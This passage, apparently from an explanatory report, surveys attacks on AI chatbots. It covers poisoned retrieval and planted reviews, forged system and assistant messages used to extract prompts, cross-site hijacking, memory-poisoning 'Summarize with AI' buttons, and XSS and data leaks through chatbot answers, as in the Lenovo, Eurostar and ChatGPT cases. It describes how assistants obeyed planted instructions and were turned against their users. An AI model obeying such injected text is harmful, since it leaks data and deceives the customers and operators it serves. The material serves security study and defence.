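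The reordering stage sometimes helped the attacker. A language model did the reordering, so the planted text could cause it to move the product up the list before the text reached the model that wrote the recommendations. Yin and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, a small open model that they knew to be highly vulnerable, so their success rates probably do not apply to a large retailer's assistant. The comparison between attacks is more informative and suggests that searching filters out clumsy text much better than text that reads like a product description.

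### Planting false facts instead of commands

An outsider can also plant text that contains no instruction. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) showed how to make a model give a chosen false answer to a chosen question, for example that Tim Cook runs OpenAI. The researchers set two conditions for the planted text. The search must select it for that question, and the model must give the false answer when it has only that text to go on. Text that merely repeats the question would meet the first condition but might contain no answer, so the researchers wrote a separate part for each condition and joined them.

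Researchers added five texts per question, written to produce a false answer, to a collection of nearly 2.7 million passages. They had no access to the search system or the model. On a standard set of questions, the model gave the false answer 97% of the time. The size of the collection offered little protection because the model reads only the few passages the search selects, and the planted texts can crowd out the true ones.

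Later work reduced the number of planted texts to one. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) did this with text that presents the true answer as outdated and the false one as current. In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn the supposed update into a story. The story includes what people used to believe, invented events that changed it, and a claim that several institutions now agree. In one example, newly discovered studio contracts supposedly show that Hugh Grant, not Greg Wise, played Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*. An attacker could do the same on a shop's website with a false comment that the returns address changed last month.

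Lu and colleagues report success rates of 61% to 91%, depending on the model and the set of questions. The test conditions made the attack easy. The models were small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer. For one set of questions, the collection held 100 planted passages and only 115 to 127 genuine ones, so nearly half of what the search could find was false. A small shop's website may have as few pages, but it is unlikely to have that many poisoned ones.

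Training a model to ignore commands in retrieved text doesn't stop outsiders from influencing its answers, because the assistant is supposed to use the facts it retrieves. Someone who reads a dishonest review on the product page can see that a stranger wrote it and compare it with others, whereas the assistant may repeat the claim as if it came from the shop. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the example of a program that can only summarise product reviews, where instructions in a review could still boost one product or discredit others.

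### How often models follow planted instructions

Once an instruction reaches the context, its effect depends on the model and on how the plug-in presents the text. Kaya and colleagues measured this in their test shop, in an experiment they called context hijacking. They posed as a rival bottle company, Hydro Flask, that wanted to advertise through the shop's assistant. The assistant's instructions allowed it to use its web search tool only under certain conditions, but a comment on a product page told it to search for Hydro Flask regardless. A customer then asked an innocent question about the product. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the assistant ran that search and included links from the results in its answer.

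The tests covered 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and five ways of inserting the retrieved text: at the end of the system prompt, or as a separate message labelled system, assistant, user or tool. The six Anthropic and Google models do not accept a separate system message, so only the other four ways applied to them.

The researchers also varied the system prompt. A basic prompt told the assistant to act as a sales agent, a hardened one also told it not to do anything outside that role, and a third added a ban on writing code. They tested the retrieved text with and without tags marking where it began and ended. They ran each combination 10 times, for a total of 2,940 runs. The table shows how often the attack succeeded with the first two prompts. Results for the third were similar to the hardened prompt's.

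| How the software inserted the text | Basic prompt, no tags | Hardened prompt, no tags | Basic prompt, tags | Hardened prompt, tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added to the system prompt | 41% | 35% | 39% | 30% |
| Separate system message (OpenAI models only) | 38% | 24% | 8% | 2% |
| Assistant message | 15% | 10% | 18% | 21% |
| User message | 31% | 38% | 24% | 31% |
| Tool message | 13% | 6% | 9% | 9% |

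The tool label was the safest. The separate system message looks better in two columns only because that row leaves out Google's models, which were the most vulnerable. With tags, the same five OpenAI models followed the planted instruction 4% of the time under the tool label with the basic prompt, and never with the hardened one. Across all 11 models, 5–10% of attacks still succeeded when the software used the tool label and a hardened prompt.

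Adding the text to the system prompt was one of the riskiest methods, especially with more capable models. Without tags and with the basic prompt, the attack worked in nine of ten runs on Claude Sonnet 4 and in all ten on OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It never worked on the smaller GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku or Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers think the stronger models are better at following extra instructions in a system prompt, including ones that should not be there. At least three plug-ins insert text this way, and the most popular plug-in probably does too.

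Some precautions made the attack more likely to succeed. When the retrieved text carried the user label and no tags, GPT-4o ignored the planted instruction in all ten runs with the basic prompt but followed it in nine with the hardened one. Tags reduced the attack's success rate for OpenAI's models in most cases. But when the text arrived as an assistant message, tags raised the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash from zero to eight or nine runs out of ten. Operators therefore cannot assume that a precaution that works with one model will work with another.

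These models all date from 2024 to mid-2025, and providers have since trained newer ones to resist planted instructions better. The attack was also simple. The researchers had ChatGPT write five versions of the comment, tried them on some of the models and used the most effective. They wanted to compare the plug-ins' methods, not to find the strongest attack, so a determined attacker might have done better against the same models.

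### One review, many customers

Even a 5% failure rate can be a serious problem because planted text stays where it is. A planted review can affect every customer whose question retrieves it, whereas someone who types an attack into the chat window affects a single conversation and has to start again in the next. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) mentions this persistence across questions and sessions when describing knowledge poisoning.

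If the model follows the instruction with probability $p$ each time, and $n$ customers ask about the product, the chance that it hijacks at least one conversation is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

At a failure rate of 1 in 20, the chance of at least one failure among 100 customers is $1-0.95^{100}$, or about 99.4%. The chance passes 50% at the fourteenth customer.

The formula assumes that trials are independent and equally likely to fail. Real conversations on one site share the same model, system prompt and planted text, so failures may cluster. In the experiment by Kaya and colleagues, for example, the average failure rate with the tool label, the hardened prompt and no tags was 6%, but only three of the 11 models failed at all. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each failed in three runs out of ten, and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in one.

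Suppose 11 shops each use a different one of these models, and 100 customers at each shop ask about the poisoned product. If every model failed 6% of the time, nearly all the shops would have at least one hijacked conversation. At the observed rates, three shops would almost certainly have at least one and the other eight would have none. An average over many models can be far too high or too low for a particular set-up, so operators need to know the failure rate of their own.

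But ten runs are too few to show that the other eight models are safe. A model that fails 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of getting through ten runs without failing. Even a model that fails 1% of the time would have a 63% chance of at least one hijack among 100 customers.

If 5% of conversations go wrong overall, an average of five in every hundred customers are victims, whether they are spread evenly across shops or clustered in a few. A handful of victims may be enough for an attacker who wants login details, and posting the review takes almost no effort.

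The attacker can also test his review by opening the chat window as an ordinary customer, asking about the product and seeing whether the assistant follows the instructions he planted. If it doesn't, he can post another version and try again after the next crawl. Ahmed and colleagues assume that attackers will automate this testing and can ask as many questions as they like. The operator has a harder time finding out whether the assistant followed the review, since most of the plug-ins keep no record of which passages it read. Deleting the review may not end the attack immediately, because the assistant can keep using the stored copy until the crawler updates it.

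## Forged messages and taken-over conversations

A planted review gives an outsider control of one passage in the context. The conversation record is a more valuable target because it holds the messages that the model attributes to the customer, to itself and sometimes to the operator. The model cannot check this record against what really happened, so if someone alters it before it reaches the model, the model answers as though the altered version were true.

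### Forging the history

Suppose a visitor to the bottle shop has asked two questions and now types a third. If the shop uses one of the eight plug-ins that Kaya and colleagues found open to history forging, he can edit the earlier questions and answers before his browser sends them back. He could rewrite an old answer so that the assistant seems to have agreed to something, or insert a message that nobody sent.

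Seven of the eight also accepted forged messages with the system label, which visitors should never be able to use. The eighth accepted only forged assistant messages. A forged system message does not delete the operator's real instructions, which the server adds separately. The model receives both under the same label, with nothing to show which one the operator wrote.

An operator who read past conversations would probably not notice the tampering. The plug-ins' dashboards showed the assistant's original greeting even when the sender had deleted or rewritten it, and they left out all system messages, real or forged. With three of the plug-ins, the forged messages appeared in the model provider's logs, but the operator would have to know to look there.

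### A test on 300 live sites

Kaya and colleagues tested forging outside the laboratory on 300 randomly chosen sites that used the most popular plug-in. They tried to get each chatbot to reveal its system prompt, which most models are trained or told not to disclose. Asking without a forged message worked on 1% of the sites. Inserting a forged system message that told the model to disclose its instructions on request, then making a short request, worked on 56%. The same forged message, labeled as the assistant's, worked on 55%.

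At least one attempt succeeded on 219 sites, or 73%. If the two forgeries account for nearly all of these, both labels worked on about 38% of the chatbots, and each label was the only one that worked on a further 17% or 18%. An attacker who tries both therefore succeeds noticeably more often than one who stops after the first.

The researchers had no copies of the real system prompts to check against, so they counted a success when an answer contained at least three sentences that read like a system prompt, such as orders addressed to the model or a description of its role. A model could have invented such sentences, but it is unlikely to have made them all up, because 31% of the collected prompts were exact copies of known templates.

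The rise from 1% to 56% probably overstates the effect of the label, because the wording changed too. The plain question only asked for the prompt, while the forged message also gave the model a reason to hand it over. A visitor might have done better than 1% by typing that longer text into the chat window.

A leaked system prompt is also a fairly minor loss. Most of these prompts contained nothing sensitive, and four of the 17 plug-ins already sent theirs to every visitor's browser in plain text. But an attacker can learn from a prompt which rules he has to get around. The test also showed that live chatbots would act on a forged message.

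### The same words under different labels

In the laboratory, Kaya and colleagues kept the attack text the same and changed only whether it arrived as a forged system message, a forged assistant message, or part of an ordinary user message. They reused the test shop, the 11 models and the three system prompts from their experiment with planted comments.

One task was to extract the system prompt. Another, which the researchers called task hijacking, was to make the assistant write a short Python program. Despite the name, a visitor who does this is only misusing the assistant. The researchers also tested tool hijacking, where the attacker makes the assistant misuse one of its tools.

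They ran every combination ten times. They could compare all three labels only on the five OpenAI models, because the other models do not accept a separate system message.

| Task and system prompt | System, 5 OpenAI models | Assistant, 5 OpenAI models | User, 5 OpenAI models | Assistant, all 11 models | User, all 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the prompt, basic | 54% | 34% | 12% | 41% | 28% |
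| Reveal the prompt, hardened | 60% | 26% | 0% | 38% | 0% |
| Reveal the prompt, hardened with coding ban | 60% | 32% | 0% | 42% | 1% |
| Write code, basic | 98% | 52% | 0% | 59% | 10% |
| Write code, hardened | 62% | 22% | 0% | 38% | 0% |
| Write code, hardened with coding ban | 24% | 0% | 0% | 15% | 0% |

On the OpenAI models, the attack almost never worked when the text was labeled as a user message. The clearest example is GPT-4.1, which revealed its system prompt in all 30 runs with a forged system message and all 30 with a forged assistant message, but in none of the 30 runs where the same text came from the user.

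Hardening the system prompt cut prompt extraction from 28% to zero across all 11 models when attackers had to use the user label. It did not stop forged system messages from extracting the prompt. Their success rate went from 54% to 60%, a difference small enough to be chance. Hardening helped a good deal against requests for code, especially when the prompt specifically forbade coding, but even then a quarter of the forged system messages succeeded. To forbid specific tasks, the operator also has to guess which ones people will try.

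Results also depended on the model. OpenAI's o4-mini did not reveal its prompt under any label. With the basic prompt, GPT-4.1 mini revealed it in none of the ten runs with a forged system message but in six with a user message. Google's three models, also with the basic prompt, revealed it more often in response to a user message (83%) than to a forged assistant message (60%). Protecting the conversation history won't stop a model from revealing its prompt to ordinary users.

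### What changing a label does to the model's training

Kaya and colleagues attribute the results to instruction hierarchy training, which teaches a model to refuse when a user tries to override a system message. History forging lets the attacker change the single token that marks the role from "user" to "system". The model then receives a hostile instruction with the operator's label, which the training examples did not include. This is a distribution shift, meaning that conditions differ from those in training, and what the model learned may not carry over. If Kaya and colleagues are right, tests that use only genuine labels will overstate how well the defence works on real websites.

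A simpler explanation is that a model that has learned to obey system messages also obeys forged ones because it cannot tell them from real ones. The experiments cannot distinguish between the two explanations, since both predict that a system label makes an attack more effective.

The two explanations suggest different remedies. If the problem is unfamiliar input, a provider could add forged system messages to the training examples. If the model is doing what it learned to do, that training might also make it less likely to follow real operators who change their instructions partway through a conversation. I think the second explanation fits the forged system messages better, but it explains the forged assistant messages less well. Those rank below the user in OpenAI's order of authority, yet they still outperformed the user label in most of the tests.

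Guo and colleagues' formal version of the hierarchy doesn't help either, because it only settles conflicts between different roles. Suppose the real system message forbids revealing the prompt and the forged one requires it. No answer can satisfy both, so under a literal reading of the rule, the model should disregard the system role's instructions, including the operator's real ones. Models don't work through the formula like this, but the example shows how much the scheme depends on software keeping strangers out of the system role.

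The researchers told the makers of all eight plug-ins about the flaw in October 2024. By December, the most popular plug-in had moved message handling to its server. The makers of the second most popular one replied that some of its features need to modify messages. That plug-in remained vulnerable but began logging a warning when it detected a forgery. The other six plug-ins still had the flaw when the study came out. The researchers' April 2025 counts for the seven unrepaired plug-ins add up to about 5,700 sites, although not all of those sites had a working chatbot.

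### When forgery becomes a hijack

Someone who forges the history of his own conversation is misusing the assistant, because he writes the false messages himself, knows what they do, and is the only person the assistant answers. It is still misuse even though he has impersonated the operator, which the visitor who bought a one-dollar Chevrolet did not do.

Storing the history in each visitor's browser limits the damage in one way, since a forger who edits his own record doesn't change anyone else's. To turn forgery into a hijack, an outsider has to get a message into another person's conversation or make that person's assistant act on it. He might get the server to accept him as a participant in that conversation, connect through the victim's browser, find a channel between two accounts that should be separate, or get the victim to click a link that writes the message for them.

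### Eurostar's unchecked identifiers

In 2025, Ross Donald of the British security firm Pen Test Partners was using the website of Eurostar, the Channel Tunnel train operator, when he found four flaws in its chatbot. CX Today's *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* explains that they were familiar web security weaknesses, made worse by the language model. The chat window and the design included safety controls, but the server did not consistently enforce them.

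One flaw let attackers forge the conversation history. The browser sent the whole conversation with each request, but according to Hackaday (2026), the server checked only the newest message for forbidden content. An attacker could end with an empty or harmless message and put the real request in an earlier one, which reached the model unchecked. Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws* reports that the researchers used this to make the chatbot reveal its internal instructions and which model it ran on.

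That flaw affected only the sender's own conversation. A more worrying one for other customers was that the server did not properly verify the codes that identify conversations and messages. Long random codes are practically impossible to guess, but they can leak through a log or a shared link, so a server should also check that the person sending a code is the one it was issued to. Without that check, an outsider who obtained a customer's code might be able to read the customer's conversation or add messages to it.

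It is unclear whether this would have worked on Eurostar's site. According to a critical analysis on mldangelo.pages.dev, Pen Test Partners called these findings vulnerabilities without demonstrating access to another user's data, an unauthorized action or any effect on another user. In several cases, the firm described what could happen if the chatbot had more capabilities. TechRadar's *Eurostar chatbot security flaws almost left customers exposed to possible security threats* reports that Eurostar had not connected its customer database to the chatbot, so there was no direct risk of customer data leaking at the time.

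The objection is a fair description of the evidence. The researchers showed that people could misuse the chatbot, and they found a missing ownership check that could have allowed a hijack. But the missing check is still worth fixing before anyone exploits it, particularly if the company might later let the chatbot look up bookings, because the same mistake could then expose a traveller's plans.

Eurostar has since fixed the flaws. It also clashed with Pen Test Partners over how the firm had reported them. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Pen Test Partners says it was told its actions could be viewed as blackmail.

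### Taking over a chat connection from another website

An outsider who can use the customer's own browser may not need a stolen identifier. This is possible with some chatbots that use WebSockets, connections that stay open so the server can send an answer a few words at a time. Three of the 17 plug-ins, found on about 1,240 sites in April 2025, work this way.

Browsers usually stop a page on one site from reading another site's responses to ordinary web requests, but this restriction doesn't cover WebSockets. A page on any site can make the browser open a connection to the shop's chat server, and the browser may attach the shop's cookies, the small files that identify the visitor. The browser also sends the address of the site the request came from, so the server can refuse connections from unfamiliar sites. If the server checks only for a valid cookie, it treats the connection as the customer's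 own.

In cross-site WebSocket hijacking, a customer who is logged in to a shop opens the attacker's page in another tab. Code on that page connects to the chat server as the customer, sends questions and reads the answers without opening a chat window. If the assistant can look up orders, the attacker can ask where the customer's parcel is going. The real customer could have asked the same questions, so the attacker doesn't need to trick the model, and role labels and training against prompt injection don't help.

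Many browsers now withhold a site's cookies when another site starts the connection, unless the first site has asked for an exception. This stops the attack on many ordinary websites. But a chatbot embedded in another company's page may need that exception to recognise returning visitors, which would remove the protection.

Kaya and colleagues did not test the three plug-ins for this flaw, and left attacks that use traditional web vulnerabilities to future research. They found that none of the three allowed history forging, because the open connection kept track of the conversation and the browser did not have to send the history back each time. An operator who switches to such a plug-in to prevent forgery still has to make sure the server checks where connections come from.

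### A hidden channel between ChatGPT accounts

In September 2026, the security company Check Point reported a more elaborate way into other people's ChatGPT sessions. OffSeq's *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox* (2026) summarises the attack as a way to run tasks in a victim's session without revealing them in the conversation.

ChatGPT sometimes answers a question by writing and running code in a container, an environment that is supposed to be isolated from other users' containers. The containers could not reach the internet directly, but code often needs ready-made software packages, so OpenAI let all of them use one internal service that supplied these packages.

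IlSoftware.it's *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account* ("ChatGPT, a hidden channel allowed data theft between accounts") reports that the service could attach short notes, each with a name and a value, to the files it stored. The containers only needed to download packages, but their credentials also let them change these notes. Check Point's researchers wrote a test note from one ChatGPT account and read it from another. The credentials were already in the container, so the researchers needed no extra password.

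By itself, this let two accounts exchange notes only if both were looking for them. To control someone else's session, the attacker first had to get an instruction into it. He could do this with a malicious prompt that the victim copied, a shared conversation, or a custom GPT, which is a version of ChatGPT that another user has set up. The attack then worked roughly like this:

1. The planted instruction made the victim's session check the shared notes for tasks.
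2. The attacker, using his own account, left a task there.
3. The victim sent an ordinary message. ChatGPT answered it, and also fetched the task and carried it out.
4. ChatGPT wrote the result into the notes, where the attacker collected it.

In the demonstration, the task was to retrieve data from the Gmail account the victim had connected to ChatGPT. The victim saw a normal answer to their question. ETN's *ChatGPT:stä löytyi vakava tietoturva-aukko* ("A serious security hole found in ChatGPT") reports that the only sign was a small notice beside the answer, "Talked to Gmail". Someone who had asked about the weather might have missed the notice or found it odd.

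An attacker who can get a malicious prompt into a session can already do a lot of harm. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* compares the flaw with ShadowLeak, a September 2025 attack in which the security company Radware hid instructions in an email to a victim whose ChatGPT research agent could read Gmail. With Check Point's channel, the attacker could leave new tasks after the victim's session had begun, so the first instruction only had to make ChatGPT look for messages. The channel also let the attacker get answers out of a container with no direct internet access.

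Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel*, published in March 2026, had already described another way out of these containers, a hidden path to the public internet. A single malicious prompt could use it to leak messages and uploaded files. The two flaws were in different places, but in both cases the container was less isolated than intended.

An attacker could exploit the September flaw only if the victim took in the first instruction, and could then reach only the services the victim had connected to ChatGPT, such as Gmail, Google Drive or Microsoft Teams. OpenAI has shut down the internal service that carried the notes. Gulf News' *Users are urged to be careful about what they connect* says the discovery does not mean attackers are secretly reading everyone's accounts. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports Check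 Point's warning that other AI platforms may have similar weaknesses.

### Links that write the user's message

The attacks on identifiers, connections and containers all depend on flaws that a company can repair. Another attack uses a feature that many assistants offer deliberately. A link can contain a question, and clicking it opens a new conversation with the question already filled in. Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok all support such links, according to Microsoft (2026).

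Whoever creates the link writes the message, but the assistant receives it as the user's, so the attacker doesn't have to forge the user label. The same is true when a victim pastes altered text into ChatGPT, but the link requires only one click.

The prompt's full text may be visible in the link's address or the assistant's input box. But few people read a long web address before clicking, and Microsoft describes links whose prompts run as soon as the assistant opens.

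### "Summarize with AI" buttons

Microsoft found companies using these links for advertising, a practice it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. For example, a blog post has a button labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking it opens the reader's assistant with a request to summarise the page and an added instruction to remember the company as a trusted source, or to recommend it in future conversations.

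The attack depends on the memory feature that many general assistants now have. The software around the model can save facts about the user, such as a preferred writing style or an ongoing project, and add them to the context in later conversations. If the assistant saves the sentence from the button, it will treat the advertisement as one of the user's preferences.

Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic. They found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in finance, health, legal services and other industries. All the companies were real businesses, including one that sold security products, and none appeared to be criminal. The most aggressive prompts tried to put whole paragraphs of marketing copy into the assistant's memory.

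The companies needed little technical skill. The researchers traced the trend to free tools, including a ready-made software package that adds such buttons to a website. The tools' makers advertise them as a growth hack, a successor to the tricks that websites have long used to rank higher in search results.

By the four questions, these buttons are a hijack whenever they work, though the companies may see them as ordinary marketing. The company writes the instruction, the user gets biased advice, the user doesn't know why, and the assistant acts on the user's saved preferences. Even though the company is a legitimate business, a reader who wanted a summary still gets hidden advertising.

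How often this works is unknown. Microsoft counted prompts but not how many people clicked or how many memories changed. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behavior people had reported in its own assistant, Copilot. Microsoft also looked for the website buttons in email traffic, so its count of 31 companies is a poor guide to how many sites use them. The findings do show that businesses are trying this and that someone has made it easy for others to do the same.

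### How long a planted memory lasts

A successful entry could affect advice unrelated to the original page. In a hypothetical example from Microsoft, a finance chief clicks a summary button on a blog post and forgets about it. Weeks later, they ask the assistant to compare cloud computing providers. It strongly recommends the company from the blog post, and the firm signs a contract worth millions. The earlier conversation is closed, so nothing in the new one would show where the recommendation came from.

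In 2023, Greshake and colleagues showed in a mock application that an attack stored in memory could return after a reset. The buttons are an attempt to do something similar to real users. A planted memory affects only one person, but across any number of subjects. A site's operator can find and delete a planted review, but can't remove a memory that was planted through the site. The user can delete entries they don't recognise in the assistant's memory settings, but they first have to suspect that something is there.

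Microsoft also raises the possibility that an assistant that has learned to treat a whole website as authoritative might trust strangers' comments there too. Many of the sites with these buttons have comment sections or forums, so a company that plants a memory to promote itself could make a later attack by someone else more effective. Microsoft does not report testing this.

Most of the evidence about memory comes from general assistants. A shop's assistant would be exposed to the same attack if it accepted pre-filled questions and remembered customers between visits. A competitor could then send the shop's customers a link containing a pre-filled question about a bottle and an instruction to remember that the customer prefers another brand. Keeping reviews out of the assistant's context would not stop this, because the text would arrive as the customer's own question.

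## Answers that carry an attack into the browser

Reviews, forged messages and pre-filled links all give an outsider some influence over what an assistant writes. The damage also depends on what the chat window does with the answer. A badly built window treats the answer as part of the page's code instead of just displaying it as text, so anyone who can influence the answer may be able to run a program in someone else's browser.

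### From an answer to a stolen session

HTML, the language of web pages, combines text with markup, the codes that place headings, links and images on the page. It can also contain JavaScript, which is code that the browser runs. Models usually format their answers in Markdown, a simpler notation for features such as bold text and links, and the chat window converts it to HTML. If the chat window also passes on any HTML the model has written, the browser treats that code the same way as the operator's own.

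This allows cross-site scripting (XSS), in which an attacker gets their own code into a website's page and other people's browsers run it as if it belonged there. The attacker often wants the session cookie, which the browser sends with each request to show that the user has already logged in. An attacker who copies the cookie can often use the account without a password.

The attacker first gets the model to read their text. The model then writes an answer that contains markup, and a browser displays the answer and runs the code in it. The browser may belong to a customer or to an employee reading the conversation in the company's support console. The code sends that person's session cookie to the attacker.

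Programmers have known for decades not to trust what visitors type. But they can easily overlook that a stranger may have controlled part of an assistant's answer, because the answer comes from the company's own server.

An attacker can also do harm without any code, depending on what the chat window allows.

| What the answer contains | What the browser does | What the reader has to do |
|---|---|---|
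| Words only | Displays them | Believe them and act on them |
| A link | Makes it clickable | Click it |
| An image on the attacker's server | Fetches it at once, which contacts that server | Nothing |
| A QR code | Displays it | Scan it with a phone |
| Page code | Runs it with the reader's access to the site | Nothing, beyond opening the conversation |

### Lenovo's support staff

In August 2025, the technology news site Cybernews reported that its researchers had found this weakness in Lena, the customer service assistant on the website of the computer maker Lenovo. According to Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025), the attack took a single 400-character prompt.

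The researchers began their prompt with an ordinary question about a laptop's specifications. They then asked for the answer in several formats, including HTML, in the order that Lenovo's server expected. They also asked for an image from a nonexistent address, with code that made the browser send its cookies to their server when the image failed to load. They ended the prompt by insisting that the customer needed the image to make a decision.

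Lena wrote what the prompt asked for, and Lenovo's server saved it in the conversation history. At that point, an attacker would have captured only his own cookies, but he could then ask to speak to a human. When a support employee opened the conversation, the image would fail to load again, and the employee's browser would send the attacker the employee's cookies.

With those cookies, the attacker could log in to the support system as the employee and read live chats with other customers, and possibly old ones. Other code could change what the employee saw, record keystrokes or open a fake login page. The researchers also thought an attacker might be able to run commands on Lenovo's systems, but they did not try. This is their most speculative claim, since browsers normally keep page code away from the rest of the computer.

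Lenovo confirmed and fixed the flaw, and said the researchers' report had let it do so without putting customers at risk. CPO Magazine's *Researchers Able to Abuse Lenovo’s “People-Pleasing” AI Chatbot* notes that it is unclear whether criminals had used the flaw before then.

Judged by the four questions, the attack starts as misuse, because the attacker types instructions into his own conversation. It becomes a hijack when the employee opens the chat, because the code then runs with the employee's authority and without the employee's knowledge.

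In principle, a planted review could do the same to customers. If the bottle shop's chat window ran code in the assistant's answers, a reviewer could try to make the assistant include malicious code whenever a customer asked about the product. Cybernews did not test this attack. It would probably be less reliable, because the model would have to copy working code out of a passage it had received only as background.

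### Yellow.ai's repair

A month later, Cybernews reported a similar flaw at Yellow.ai, which sells customer service assistants to companies such as Sony, Hyundai and Domino's. *Flaw at major enterprise chatbot maker leads to cookie theft* describes how the researchers got one of the company's own chatbots to write HTML and JavaScript that then ran. As at Lenovo, the researchers believed an attacker could steal a support employee's session cookie and take over the account.

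Yellow.ai disputes how serious this was. It told Cybernews that the flaw affected only an experimental chatbot used internally for research, and that no customer data was exposed. In *Yellow.ai’s Own Chatbot Got Tricked Into Generating Malicious Code, Reports* (Willing, 2025), the company describes the chatbot slightly differently, as a demonstration on its corporate website. Both descriptions may be true, but strangers can reach a chatbot on a public website. The researchers did not know whether Yellow.ai's clients used the same software, so their finding is not evidence that customers of Sony or Domino's were at risk.

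Yellow.ai did not acknowledge the report at first, but it changed its software to display generated code as ordinary text. Browsers no longer ran the malicious code that the chatbot would still write for anyone who asked. This kind of fix is more dependable than training a model to resist injections, because the chat window displays code as text in every answer, whatever prompt produced it.

Chat software can have the same weakness even when no model is involved. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, published two examples in October 2025. In *CVE-2025-8349* (2025), an attacker uploads a PDF through the Tawk chat service, and code in the file runs when other users open it. In *CVE-2025-11952* (2025), the code is in a chat transcript that the Oct8ne chatbot sends by email. ChatterMate, a tool for building AI chatbots without programming, ran code that people typed into the chat,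 according to SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-24399* (2026). Eurostar's chatbot also allowed cross-site scripting, as Security.NL's *Kwetsbaarheden in AI-chatbot maakten omzeilen van guardrails mogelijk* ("Vulnerabilities in AI chatbot made it possible to bypass guardrails") reports.

An operator who makes the customer's chat window safe may therefore still have an unsafe transcript, file viewer or staff console.

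### A chat window that runs code on purpose

Some products can't display all code as text because they need to run it. ChatGPT, for example, can write a small web page and show a working preview of it in the conversation. The preview runs in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the page that keeps its code away from the user's cookies and other data.

In October 2026, the security company Parameter described a way out of the sandbox. Infobae's *Un fallo de ChatGPT permitía acceder a conversaciones privadas* (2026) ("A ChatGPT flaw allowed access to private conversations") explains that the researchers created a conversation containing a preview and a mathematical graphic, then shared it with ChatGPT's normal sharing link. ChatGPT displayed the graphic with MathLive, a software component that has an on-screen keyboard for typing formulas. The keyboard accepted messages from other windows without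 properly checking their source and could insert their contents into the page, which let the attacker's code run as part of ChatGPT's own website.

When someone else opened the link, the code could list that person's conversations, open private ones, send extracts to the attacker and take actions on the account. The code ran in the victim's logged-in session, so the attacker didn't need to steal a cookie. At first the victim had to click on the preview, but the researchers later made it open automatically.

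Parameter reported the flaw on October 18, and OpenAI had blocked the attack on ChatGPT's website by October 26. OpenAI paid the researchers $5,000, which Willison thought might be low for a flaw this serious. The researchers had tested the attack only on their own accounts and found no evidence that anyone had used it on real users.

### Data that leaves through an image or a link

An attacker can get data out of a conversation without running any code. To display an image from another server, the browser sends that server a request containing the image's address, which can include extra text. Suppose a planted review makes the bottle shop's assistant write the address of an image on the attacker's server, with the customer's order number at the end. As soon as the answer appears, the customer's browser requests the image and sends the order number to that server.

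A link can leak data in the same way, but only if the customer clicks it, as with the "exclusive" link in Greshake and colleagues' Bing Chat test.

Providers try to prevent such leaks by checking addresses. ChatGPT blocks links to sites it classifies as unsafe, but the security company Tenable found a way around this check. Express Computer's *Seven Critical Vulnerabilities Open ChatGPT to Data Theft and Hijacking* explains that ChatGPT treated as safe certain addresses belonging to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, that forward visitors to another site, so an attacker could hide a malicious destination behind one of them.

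Tenable also found a formatting error that hid part of a message from the user while the model could still read it. In another attack, ChatGPT's web search component picked up instructions from a page and repeated them in its output, which ChatGPT then read as part of the conversation. An attacker who combined the two could leave an instruction in the conversation that the user would not see. OpenAI had fixed some but not all of Tenable's seven findings when Tenable published them.

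In June 2026, OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits ChatGPT's outside connections. It is meant to keep data from leaving even after an injection succeeds, so it has to cover every feature that can open a connection.

Check Point found a way around ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026). The flaw was again in the web page previews, but it was different from Parameter's. ChatGPT blocked a preview from opening a new window directly, but a second frame inside the preview could still open one, free of the sandbox's restrictions. An attacker could use that window to send out chat messages or to show the victim a fake ChatGPT update containing malware. In the desktop app, the attacker could get the data without the victim clicking anything. OpenAI fixed the flaw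 in September 2026, before Check Point published the details in November.

### A false alert after a real summary

In May 2026, Andi Ahmeti, a researcher at the security company Permiso, demonstrated *ChatGPhish*, an attack that needed only links and images. On a project page on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, he added instructions for any model that summarised the page to follow a fixed layout, with an account notice after the summary. He then opened the page in Firefox and used the browser's menu to ask ChatGPT for a summary.

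ChatGPT summarised the project correctly. Below the summary, it wrote that someone had added a new device to the user's account, and gave a link to a site Ahmeti controlled. Nothing on the screen showed that the notice came from the web page and not from OpenAI.

In a second version, he replaced the link with a QR code. A careful reader can hover over a link to see where it leads, and a password manager may detect a fake site. A QR code moves the victim to a phone, where the computer's protections no longer apply.

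A third version used an image to send the attacker's server the reader's IP address, browser type and the exact time of the answer. This could confirm that a particular target had read the page through ChatGPT, but it did not reveal anything from the conversation. The attack also worked on a page that Ahmeti hosted himself, so GitHub was not the cause. He gives no success rate.

Ahmeti reported the problem to OpenAI on April 29, and OpenAI answered the next day that it could not reproduce it. He sent a fuller report on May 1, which OpenAI first classed as not applicable and then as a duplicate of an earlier report. Xakep's *Уязвимость ChatGPhish позволяет использовать ChatGPT для фишинговых атак* ("ChatGPhish vulnerability allows ChatGPT to be used for phishing attacks", 2026) says that he asked how his finding differed from the earlier one and got no reply. The problem was still there when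 he published on May 29. The Register, a technology news site, reproduced it the same day, according to *ChatGPhish* (2026), an article by the software company CloudEagle.

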